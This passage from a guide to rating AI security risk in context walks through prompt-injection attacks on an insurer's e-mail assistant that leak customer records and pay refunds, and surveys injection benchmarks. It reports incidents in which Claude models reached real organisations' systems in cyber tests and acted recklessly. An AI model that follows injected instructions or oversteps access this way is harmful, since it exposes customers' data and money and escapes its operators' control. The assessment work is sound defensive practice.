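The observed rate is 6 ÷ 200 = 3 per cent. Another 200 trials might easily have produced three successes or ten, so the assessor also calculates a 95 per cent interval. The Wilson interval suits small rates, and *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses it for injection tests too. For a rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, it is

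(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

= (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192

≈ 1.4% to 6.4%

A stranger can send System B many e-mails, so the table uses the earlier formula for repeated, independent attempts. It assumes that each success produces the largest refund the assistant can pay by itself.

| Rate per e-mail | Chance of at least one success in 50 | Expected refund loss from 50 e-mails |
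|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 50% | €350 |
| 3% | 78% | 50 × 0.03 × €500 = €750 |
| 6.4% | 96% | €1,600 |

The 78 per cent is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that older model by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks got through 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent. But if an attacker repeated a wording that worked half the time, 50 copies would cost the insurer an expected €12,500.

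Even that would be a tolerable loss for an insurer, so the refunds alone don't justify a high rating. The customer records matter more because they include medical details from claims, and the insurer can't undo a disclosure of those details, whereas it can write off €750. One search can return up to 200 records. At a 3 per cent success rate, 50 e-mails would lead to 1.5 successes on average, which could expose about 300 records.

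### Following the injected instruction

In System A, an instruction can reach the model only if an employee types it or the personnel office puts it in the handbook. An employee who types one is the only person who sees the result. Personnel staff could already mislead their colleagues by writing false handbook text, so the assistant gives them no new power. The likelihood is very low and the impact is low, so the risk is very low under NIST's table. The assessor records an observation to watch and asks the head of personnel to report if anyone else becomes able to write to the handbook or if the assistant gains a tool.

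In System B, anyone with an e-mail account can supply the text. The code words show only that the model follows some injected instructions, so the assessor tests the rest of the attack path. They replace the code word in an e-mail that worked with a request to send a fictitious customer's record to an outside mailbox. The record arrives on the third try. Another e-mail produces a €500 refund to a test account. These results show that both attacks are possible, but the success rate for harmful requests may differ from 3 per cent, since CAISI found that success varied greatly between tasks.

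Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks in practice. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* describes a customer-service agent, modelled on one used by the consultancy McKinsey, that e-mailed a researcher the contents of a customer database without any human action. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about the same demonstration, says the injection no longer works. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe agents that read e-mail and could disclose another customer's data or approve a $4,200 refund.

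There is also some evidence that criminals try this. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. On NIST's scale for the relevance of a threat, a report from a trusted source makes the attack "anticipated". It would be "expected" if the insurer's peers or partners had seen it, and "confirmed" if the insurer had. Because System B also has a public address and can pay out money, the assessor rates the likelihood of an attempt as high.

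The assessor rates the chance of success as high, using NIST's verbal definition, "highly likely", because the complete attack worked within three tries and a stranger can keep sending e-mails. NIST's scales also have numbers beside the words, and "moderate" covers 21 to 79. Entering 78 per cent as a score of 78 would make the chance of success, the overall likelihood and the risk all moderate. Three more e-mails would raise the chance to 80 per cent, where "high" begins, and the risk would rise with it. A rating shouldn't depend on whether someone assumed 50 attempts or 53. NIST also states that its likelihood values are scores based on evidence and judgement, not likelihoods in the strict statistical sense.

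The impact is high as well. A leak of 200 records might be moderate, but an attacker could repeat the search with other surnames until they had most of the database. Notifying and compensating that many customers could cause a major financial loss. Because likelihood and impact are both high, the risk is high.

### The service account and the passed check

The attack on System B does so much harm partly because of the system's service account. The configuration check measured write access, but a leak needs only read access, so the assessor confirms separately that the account can read every record. None of the assistant's tools edits customer records, so write access isn't part of the attack path today, but it would be if a developer added an editing tool.

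Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a similar weakness in two assistants that companies were using in production. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive permissions instead of using the requester's permissions. In System B, a stranger whose injection succeeds likewise gains the use of an account that covers every customer.

System A has the same kind of account because the installer creates it. But the assistant has no tool that could use it, and its server isn't allowed to fetch the account's key. The likelihood is therefore very low, so the risk is low despite the high impact. NIST suggests moving threats without a usable weakness to the end of the list or to a separate table, so that assessors can reconsider them in the next assessment. The assessor does this and suggests removing the access anyway, since nothing needs it.

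The approval threshold passes in both systems. In System A it has no effect. In System B the setting matches the policy, so a stranger can collect €500 without any employee looking at the request. The insurer wrote the policy for clerks, who would notice if a caller had no reason to expect a refund. The policy also sets no limit on the number of refunds and doesn't cover outgoing e-mail. A scanner can't detect this problem because the fault is in the criterion it checks against.

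The injection rate, the service account and the approval threshold belong in one finding for System B. If the account could read only the relevant customer's record and a person approved every refund, a successful injection would do little harm. If the model never followed injected instructions, a stranger couldn't misuse the account or the threshold by e-mail.

### The remaining measurements

Keeping logs for 7 days breaches a mandatory requirement in both systems, so it is a finding in both. NIST counts the costs and sanctions of non-compliance as harm, but for System A these would be negligible, and the risk is very low. For System B, the insurer needs the logs to find out whose records have leaked. If a customer complained three weeks after an attack, the logs would be gone, and the insurer might have to warn every customer. This risk is moderate, so the repair is more urgent in System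 B.

System A's open interface exposes only the handbook, which every employee can already read. The assessor records it as an observation to watch, in case the assistant is later given confidential documents or tools. With System B, the assessor sends requests from an ordinary office laptop and receives a test customer's record five times out of five. About 3,000 employees and contractors could do the same, and without a login the log wouldn't identify them. The assessor considers an attempt unlikely, but one would almost certainly succeed. This gives a moderate overall likelihood and, with a high impact, a moderate risk. The open interface is a separate finding because an attacker can use it without the e-mail attack, and requiring a login would block this route but not the e-mail attack.

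A new model version could change the injection rate greatly. In one of Anthropic's injection tests without safeguards, the success rate was 31.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.70 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. In 50 independent attempts, a stranger would have a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at the 0.93 per cent rate, and would be practically certain to do so at the 31.5 per cent rate.

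The model version doesn't affect System A's security. Even if a new model followed every injected instruction, no outsider could supply one, so there is no finding. For System B, the assessor records an observation and asks the platform team to repeat the injection test whenever the model name in the log changes. If the insurer decided to rely on the model to resist injection instead of restricting its tools, the unpinned version would become a finding.

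| Measurement | System A: path and impact | System A: risk and outcome | System B: path and impact | System B: risk and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 instructions followed | Only personnel staff could plant one for others; a false answer | Very low; observation | Any stranger can send one; leaked records and refunds | High; part of the combined finding |
| Account can write to all records | No tool or key to use it; all records in theory | Low; observation | The search tool can read every record | High; part of the combined finding |
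| Logs kept for 7 days | Breach of the 90-day rule; negligible harm | Very low; finding | Breach of the 90-day rule; the insurer can't trace a leak | Moderate; finding |
| Model version not fixed | No outsider can supply text | Very low; no finding | The injection rate may change without notice | No separate rating; observation |
| Interface without a login | Gives access only to the handbook | Very low; observation | Any employee can obtain customer records | Moderate; finding |
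| Approval threshold passes | No refund tool | No path; no finding | €500 per refund, with no limit on their number | High; part of the combined finding |

System A has one finding and System B has three. Counting failed checks would have given both systems the same total and left out the approval threshold.

### The combined finding in full

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger's e-mail can make System B disclose customer records and pay refunds |
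| Criterion | Threshold approved before testing: any path to harm with a moderate or higher risk |
| Condition | The assistant follows some instructions hidden in e-mails. Its account can read every customer record, it sends replies without approval, and it pays refunds of up to €500 without approval |
| Evidence | 6 of 200 injected instructions followed (3%, 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%). One adapted e-mail sent a fictitious customer's record to an outside mailbox on the third try. Another produced a €500 refund, which the test payment record confirms |
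| Cause | The insurer applied a refund policy for clerks to software, and nobody reviewed the account's permissions when developers connected the assistant to the public mailbox |
| Effect in this use | Strangers could obtain customers' medical details, up to 200 records per search. Expected refund loss from 50 e-mails is about €750, or €12,500 if the attacker repeats a wording that works half the time |
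| Context relied on | Public mailbox, search across all customers, replies to any address, no limit on the number of refunds; all confirmed in the live settings on 27 November |
| Rating | High: likelihood high, impact high. The exposure of records determines the rating |
| Confidence | High that both attacks work; medium on how often, because the 200 trials used a harmless instruction |
| Owner | The head of customer service decides about the assistant, and the finance director about the refund policy |
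| Immediate measure | Staff approve every reply that contains customer data, starting today |
| Options for repair | Send record details only to the address on the policy; limit each search to the customer concerned; pay refunds only to the account that paid the premium |
| Deadline | Report on 4 December, decision by 11 December, repair within two weeks of the decision |
| Test for closure | Repeat both attacks, try to get round each restriction, and check the mail and payment records |

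The owner might also consider a defence that Zhao and colleagues tested. It filters text before the model reads it, and separate software then allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every tested attack that would otherwise have achieved its goal. It also interrupted 1.00 per cent of 899 tool calls in harmless work. If System B made 2,000 calls a day, staff might have to handle about 20 interruptions. Zhao and colleagues designed the defence for their own test and warn against treating it as universal protection, so the insurer would have to test it on System B.

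A small retest can't show that a better filter has helped. In *DefenseComposer*'s calculation, 40 trials without a successful attack are still consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8 per cent, well above System B's original 3 per cent. The earlier approximation gives 7.5 per cent. The upper end of the Wilson interval would fall to 1.4 per cent, the lower end of the original interval, only after about 275 trials without a success.

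### Changing one fact about System A

Suppose the personnel office lets all 3,000 employees and contractors comment on handbook pages, and System A retrieves the comments along with the pages. The assistant still has no tools, and its settings haven't changed.

A dishonest employee could now write a comment that tells the assistant to send anyone who asks about pay to a fake sign-in page. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a comparable weakness at a bank. A stranger could transfer €0.02 to a customer and put an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message.

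If 50 colleagues ask about pay and the model follows the comment 3 per cent of the time, 1.5 of them will get the false answer on average. Suppose one in five people who get it enters a password. The chance of losing a password is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6 per cent per question, and the chance of losing at least one over 50 questions is 26 per cent. The assessor rates that chance of success as moderate. An attempt is unlikely because comments carry their writer's name, so the overall likelihood is low. The impact is moderate because a thief could redirect someone's salary. By itself, the injection problem is a low risk and stays below the threshold.

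The open interface changes this result because it requires no login. The employee could paste in a handbook page and a draft comment, then revise the wording until it worked. With a wording that works 60 per cent of the time, the chance of losing a password rises to 12 per cent per question and more than 99 per cent over 50 questions. An attempt is unlikely but has a very high chance of success, so the overall likelihood is moderate. The impact is also moderate, which makes the risk moderate. The injection rate and the open interface therefore form a combined finding.

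| Measurement in System A | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 200 instructions followed | Very low; observation | Moderate; part of a combined finding | 3,000 people can supply text that others' answers draw on |
| Interface without a login | Very low; observation | Moderate; part of the same finding | An attacker can practise without being identified |
| Logs kept for 7 days | Very low; finding | Low; finding | After a week, the insurer can't tell who received a false answer |
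| Model version not fixed | Very low; no finding | Low; observation | A new model may follow injected comments more often |

The service account and the approval threshold keep their earlier outcomes because System A still has no tool that could use them.

Requiring a login on the interface would make it riskier for the employee to practice but leave the comments in the model's input. If the personnel office excludes comments from what the assistant retrieves, the path closes completely. The assessor can confirm this by placing a unique phrase in a comment and checking that it never appears in the text sent to the model.

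## What measurements cannot show when the use is unknown

The insurer's assessor could tell System A from System B only by knowing how the insurer used each one. Many assessors don't have that knowledge. They can still establish useful facts, but they can't use those facts to rate the risk of a particular system.

### Who works without the context

| Assessor | What they can establish | What they usually can't see |
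|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of open-source code | Which flaws and safeguards a given version contains | Who runs it, with which settings, data and accounts |
| Evaluator of a general-purpose model | How often stated attacks succeed under stated conditions | The tools, data and safeguards that customers add |
| Buyer with a supplier's report | What the supplier tested, and whether the evidence supports its claims | Whether the results hold with the buyer's own settings |
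| Remote scanner | That a service answers from the internet, and what it lists about itself | The owner, the purpose, and the systems behind it |

The buyer is in the best position of the four because they know how they plan to use the system, which the supplier didn't know when writing the report. They can compare the supplier's test conditions with their own context record. If the supplier tested a chatbot without tools and the buyer plans to let it send e-mail, the report doesn't cover the riskiest part of the system.

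A remote scan provides the least information about how a system is used. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a search by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys for computers running Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Over 293 days, the companies found 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries (The Hacker News, 2026).

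About 48 per cent of the hosts listed tool calling among their capabilities. This shows that they support requests for tools, but their owners may not have connected any, so a hobbyist's computer and a company's order system could return the same list. SentinelOne treats the listing as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems, but it is weaker evidence than that.

The type of network was also unknown for 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method. The share with an unknown owner is probably much larger, because knowing that a machine uses a home internet provider doesn't identify the person who runs it. Thirty-six per cent of the hosts appeared in only one observation, so some may have gone offline before anyone could act.

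An open port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections, does not even show that an AI service is exposed, because other programs can use the same port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore counted a host only if the application gave a recognisable reply and there was evidence of a model. It confirmed one exposed Ollama service among the home and office network devices it examined.

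### A study of five open-source projects

Huang and colleagues tried to assess AI software from its public code in a way that others could repeat. They scored each control from 0 to 3 using files specified in advance. For access control, 0 means there is none, 1 means a basic login, 2 means that different roles have different permissions, and 3 means least privilege with a second login factor.

The rules for combining these scores draw on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and the mitigations against them. ATLAS doesn't specify which evidence proves that a mitigation is in place, so the researchers chose the controls for each one. Some controls are mandatory and others are alternatives to each other. A mitigation is as strong as its weakest mandatory control or its best alternative, whichever is lower.

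Suppose a mitigation requires access control and either rate limiting or abuse detection. KServe, one of the projects in the study, scored 2, 1 and 0 for these controls, so the mitigation would have a strength of min(2, max(1, 0)) = 1.

For each attack technique, the researchers divide the mitigations into core ones, which directly stop the attack, and optional ones. A fixed rule then gives the technique's feasibility:

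| Feasibility | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 (most feasible) | At least one core mitigation is at 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation is at 0, but one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | Every core mitigation is at 2 or more and every optional one at 1 or more, but the conditions for 0 aren't met |
| 0 | Every core mitigation is at 3 and every optional one at 2 or more |

Impact ranges from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe), and the system owner would normally supply or confirm it. A public repository doesn't show where people deploy the software, so Huang and colleagues gave every technique in every project an impact of 2 ("major"). They then multiplied feasibility by impact for each of 54 techniques and added up the results. The highest possible index is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

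Three of the five projects, KServe, vLLM and TorchServe, run models for other programs. The other two were Ultralytics, a computer vision library, and a demonstration that classifies cassava leaves. The researchers calculated each index twice, once from the actual files and once as if eight controls had the top score. The eight controls included fixed component versions, vulnerability scanning and incident response.

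| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at feasibility 3, before and after | Highest score for one technique, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19, 19 | 6, 6 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25, 25 | 6, 6 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30, 25 | 6, 6 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42, 38 | 6, 6 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54, 43 | 6, 6 |

KServe's index fell by 14 because seven techniques, each worth two points, moved from feasibility 1 to 0. The 19 most feasible techniques kept the same scores because the eight improvements didn't add the core mitigations missing against them. An attacker who can use any of those 19 gains as much from KServe as before.

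The researchers also made two real improvements in copies of KServe and vLLM by adding an automatic list of software components and an automatic code scan. One technique in each project moved from 1 to 0, which lowers the index by two points.

A fall in the index from 198 to 184 doesn't mean that KServe became 7 per cent safer or that attacks became 7 per cent less likely. Huang and colleagues call the index a heuristic summary, and several of their results show how much it depends on choices made before anyone looked at the code.

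The constant impact is the most important of these choices. KServe's feasibility levels add up to 99, so its index is 99 multiplied by the impact the assessor assumes. The index would be 99 if every successful attack did limited harm and 297 if every one did severe harm. The cassava example has the worst index in the table, but in a use where attacks did limited harm it would score 162, well below KServe's 297 in a use where they did severe harm. The published order of the projects could therefore be the reverse of their order of risk in real deployments.

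The result also depends on how the study treats missing evidence. It used only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because evidence for the others often lies outside public code. If the researchers couldn't see a control, they treated it as missing. This prevents a project from getting credit for a safeguard that may not exist, but it also gives a company that runs KServe behind a strong login gateway the same score as one that leaves it open. A context record would list the gateway as "unknown" for both companies until someone checked, then as "confirmed" for the first and "absent" for the second.

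Stricter or more lenient rules change the index even when the code stays the same. When the researchers made every control mandatory, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. When any one control could stand in for the others, KServe's score went from 192 to 172.

Two assessors, working separately, also scored KServe and vLLM. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by no more than one level in 29. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 with all disagreements counted equally and 0.73 with large ones weighted more heavily. Huang and colleagues expect such small differences to have only local effects. But 7 of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and a higher score for a control, and a 0 can raise a technique directly to the highest feasibility level.

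The study's researchers formally checked the rules with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. They tested properties such as whether a stronger control could ever raise feasibility, and the solver found no counterexample in 302 checks. The rules therefore behave as their designers intended, but the checks can't show that the designers chose the right mitigations.

The method is still useful for tracking one project over time under the same rules. A developer can see which missing control keeps a technique at 3, trace that result to a file, and fix it.

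### Scores for whole models

People who evaluate general-purpose models have a similar problem, since one model may be used in thousands of products. RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, gives each model a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reports that RiskRubric started with more than 40 models and tested each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 hostile prompts.

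*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a change to the rubric's six parts and their weights. Security counted for 25 per cent, reliability and privacy for 20 each, transparency and safety for 15 each, and reputation for 5. The new version replaces reputation with "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its intended scope. Security now counts for 20 per cent and each of the other five parts for 16.

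Suppose a model gets 40 for security and 90 for everything else. If the total is a plain weighted average, the model scores 77.5 with the old weights and 80 with the new ones. Both totals look respectable, and a buyer who reads only the total won't see that the model's security is weak.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes the score as a measure of residual risk, calculated from impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Every customer sees the same score, so the impact and likelihood can't be those in one customer's system.

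Catteddu acknowledges that assessing only models "leaves substantial attack surface unmeasured". The new version, planned for the third quarter of 2026, therefore also covers agents and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to models. This is an improvement, but a test of an agent as the supplier ships it doesn't include the buyer's data or permissions. The new version also adds a confidence index based on how many separate testing services contributed, but three services could agree about a model without having any information about how a buyer will use it.

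Sima's claim that the ratings remove guesswork from approval decisions is too strong if the decision is whether to deploy a system. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, describes a more suitable use, in which developers choose a trustworthy model and put the right guardrails around it.

Even a comparison between models may not hold under different conditions. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by placing identical malicious text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models (45 per cent), the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other, which is close to the half or so expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

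Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through returned data and 74.6 per cent through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. The two rates were closer together for most models. Testing returned data alone understated a model's higher rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

Results also depend on the software around the model. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two agent programs. In one, 55 per cent of attacks through skill files (instructions that extend what an agent can do) succeeded, compared with 45 per cent of attacks by e-mail. In the other, e-mail attacks succeeded more often, at 62.5 per cent compared with 50 per cent for skill files. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared four such set-ups and found that the measured safety rate varied by an average of 6.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 for DeepSeek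 V3.2.

The components around a model can also make the system safer than the model alone. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), two later processing steps in an agent reduced the average risk score of indirect attacks by 68 and 65 per cent. The steps gave no such protection against users who asked directly for harmful content.

Some evidence supports general rankings. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) found that models kept roughly the same order across the main parts of its benchmark. But those parts share one test design, whereas Sakib and colleagues changed where the attack entered. A buyer can therefore reasonably use a ranking to draw up a shortlist, but should then test the shortlisted models through the channels the planned system will use.

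Some safeguards depend less on the choice of model. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a structural defence, which doesn't rely on the model to refuse, with two models. The models still followed some injected instructions, but no attack achieved its goal. With only 30 attacks per model, the true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. But even without knowing which model each user will connect, a reviewer of open-source code can report that the software enforces a limit on refunds.

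### The case for ratings without context

A company choosing between ten models has no deployment to assess yet, but it can at least compare the models by testing them all with the same prompts and scoring rules. Results from ten customers' systems would mix differences between the models with differences in tools, filters and data.

Shared ratings also save work. If 200 companies use a model and each spends five days testing it, they spend 1,000 working days, many of them on the same tests. One published result can replace the repeated tests, so that each company only has to examine its own tools and permissions.

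A fixed rating is also harder for an owner to argue down. The owner of the e-mail agent might say that the mail gateway removes hostile messages, and an assessor short of time might accept this and lower the rating. The model's published grade would stay the same whatever the owner said about the gateway. RiskRubric's new rules add some protection against pressure on the testers by requiring them to keep their raw results for audit and disclose when they rate their own organisation's products.

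This protection is limited because developers can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark, and an owner can quote whichever rating service gives the best grade. Even so, it gives assessors another reason to keep the context-free rating on file. Someone who reads "D for security, lowered to low risk because only employees can supply text" knows to check whether only employees can supply text.

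### When the recorded context is false

A wrong entry in a context record can be worse than a blank one, because nobody looks for the correct information. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, the models did have internet access, and neither company knew.

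An assessor who relied on the written description would have rated these tests nearly harmless, since a break-in at an invented company hurts nobody. But in the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. The two organisations Anthropic was first able to contact hadn't noticed anything.

The same error can spread through several assessments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that three AI labs with such breaches had used the same test supplier. If three assessors copy one supplier's statement into their records, they still have only one piece of evidence.

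Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may turn out to be false. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

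The false description explains only part of what the models did. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, partly because the models had described the systems as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the description might therefore not have prevented the harm, but Anthropic believes closing the connection would have.

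The first count of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in July and found three incidents, but the search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

Assessors should test the entries that keep a rating low. If the record lists "no internet access", someone should try to open a harmless outside connection from inside the system, and try again whenever the configuration changes.

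### Reporting without deployment knowledge

An assessor who doesn't know how a system will be used can write a conditional finding, in which a measured condition leads to a harm if a fact that someone else can check is true. "This could be dangerous in some deployments" is not a conditional finding, because no system owner could tell whether it applied to them.

Suppose the insurer's assistant were open-source software, and an assessor tested it without knowing who runs it. The entry might read:

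| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured | The model followed 6 of 200 injected instructions with the default settings |
| Condition to check | Outsiders can supply text, and the assistant can send e-mail to any address without approval |
| If true | An outsider could obtain any record the assistant can read. Treat this as a finding before launch |
| If false | This route is closed. Check whether employees could misuse the assistant |
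| Assumptions | Same model and version as in the test; no further safeguard between the model and the mail tool |
| How to check | Send a test message from an outside account and ask for a fictitious record |

The first row doesn't depend on the use, so every owner can rely on it as long as the assumptions hold. Each owner has to settle the second row for their own installation, and the condition remains unresolved for lack of context until they do.

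The assessor can also rate a few plausible uses:

| Use | Who supplies the text | What the assistant can do | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers staff from a handbook | The personnel office | Reply to the person who asked | Very low |
| Drafts replies to customers | Anyone | Nothing until an employee clicks "send" | Low to moderate, depending on whether staff read the drafts |
| Answers customers by itself | Anyone | Read all records and send e-mail | High |

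An average of these ratings would be wrong for most owners, and more attack tests wouldn't narrow the range of ratings. If the assessor ran 2,000 injections and the model followed 60, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate would shrink from 1.4–6.4 per cent to 2.3–3.8 per cent. The risk would still range from very low to high, because it depends on who writes the text and what the assistant can do with it.

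When the impact is uncertain or disputed, Huang and colleagues recommend recording a lowest and a highest value, using the highest in summaries for managers, and repeating the calculation with the lowest as a check. The highest value is a sensible basis for a decision that can't wait, especially if the harm would be irreversible. But if every report shows only the worst case, nearly every weakness will look severe, and owners will again have no way to choose between them. It is better to show both values and state the unknown fact that accounts for the difference.

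The assessor then asks the owner about that fact. For the assistant, four entries from the context record would settle most of the range: who can supply input, what the assistant can do without approval, which records its account can read, and which actions staff can undo. The owner's answers need evidence, because without it "outsiders can't supply text" is only an assertion, like "the test environment has no internet access".

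Buyers who rely on a supplier's report can state how much their conclusion depends on it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic. It judged whether the information was adequate separately from how good the reasoning was, and found few areas where a little more information from Anthropic could have significantly changed its opinion.

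In a later review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A buyer can ask whether those weeks included anything like the planned use, because weeks of people chatting with a model offer little reassurance about an agent that pays refunds.
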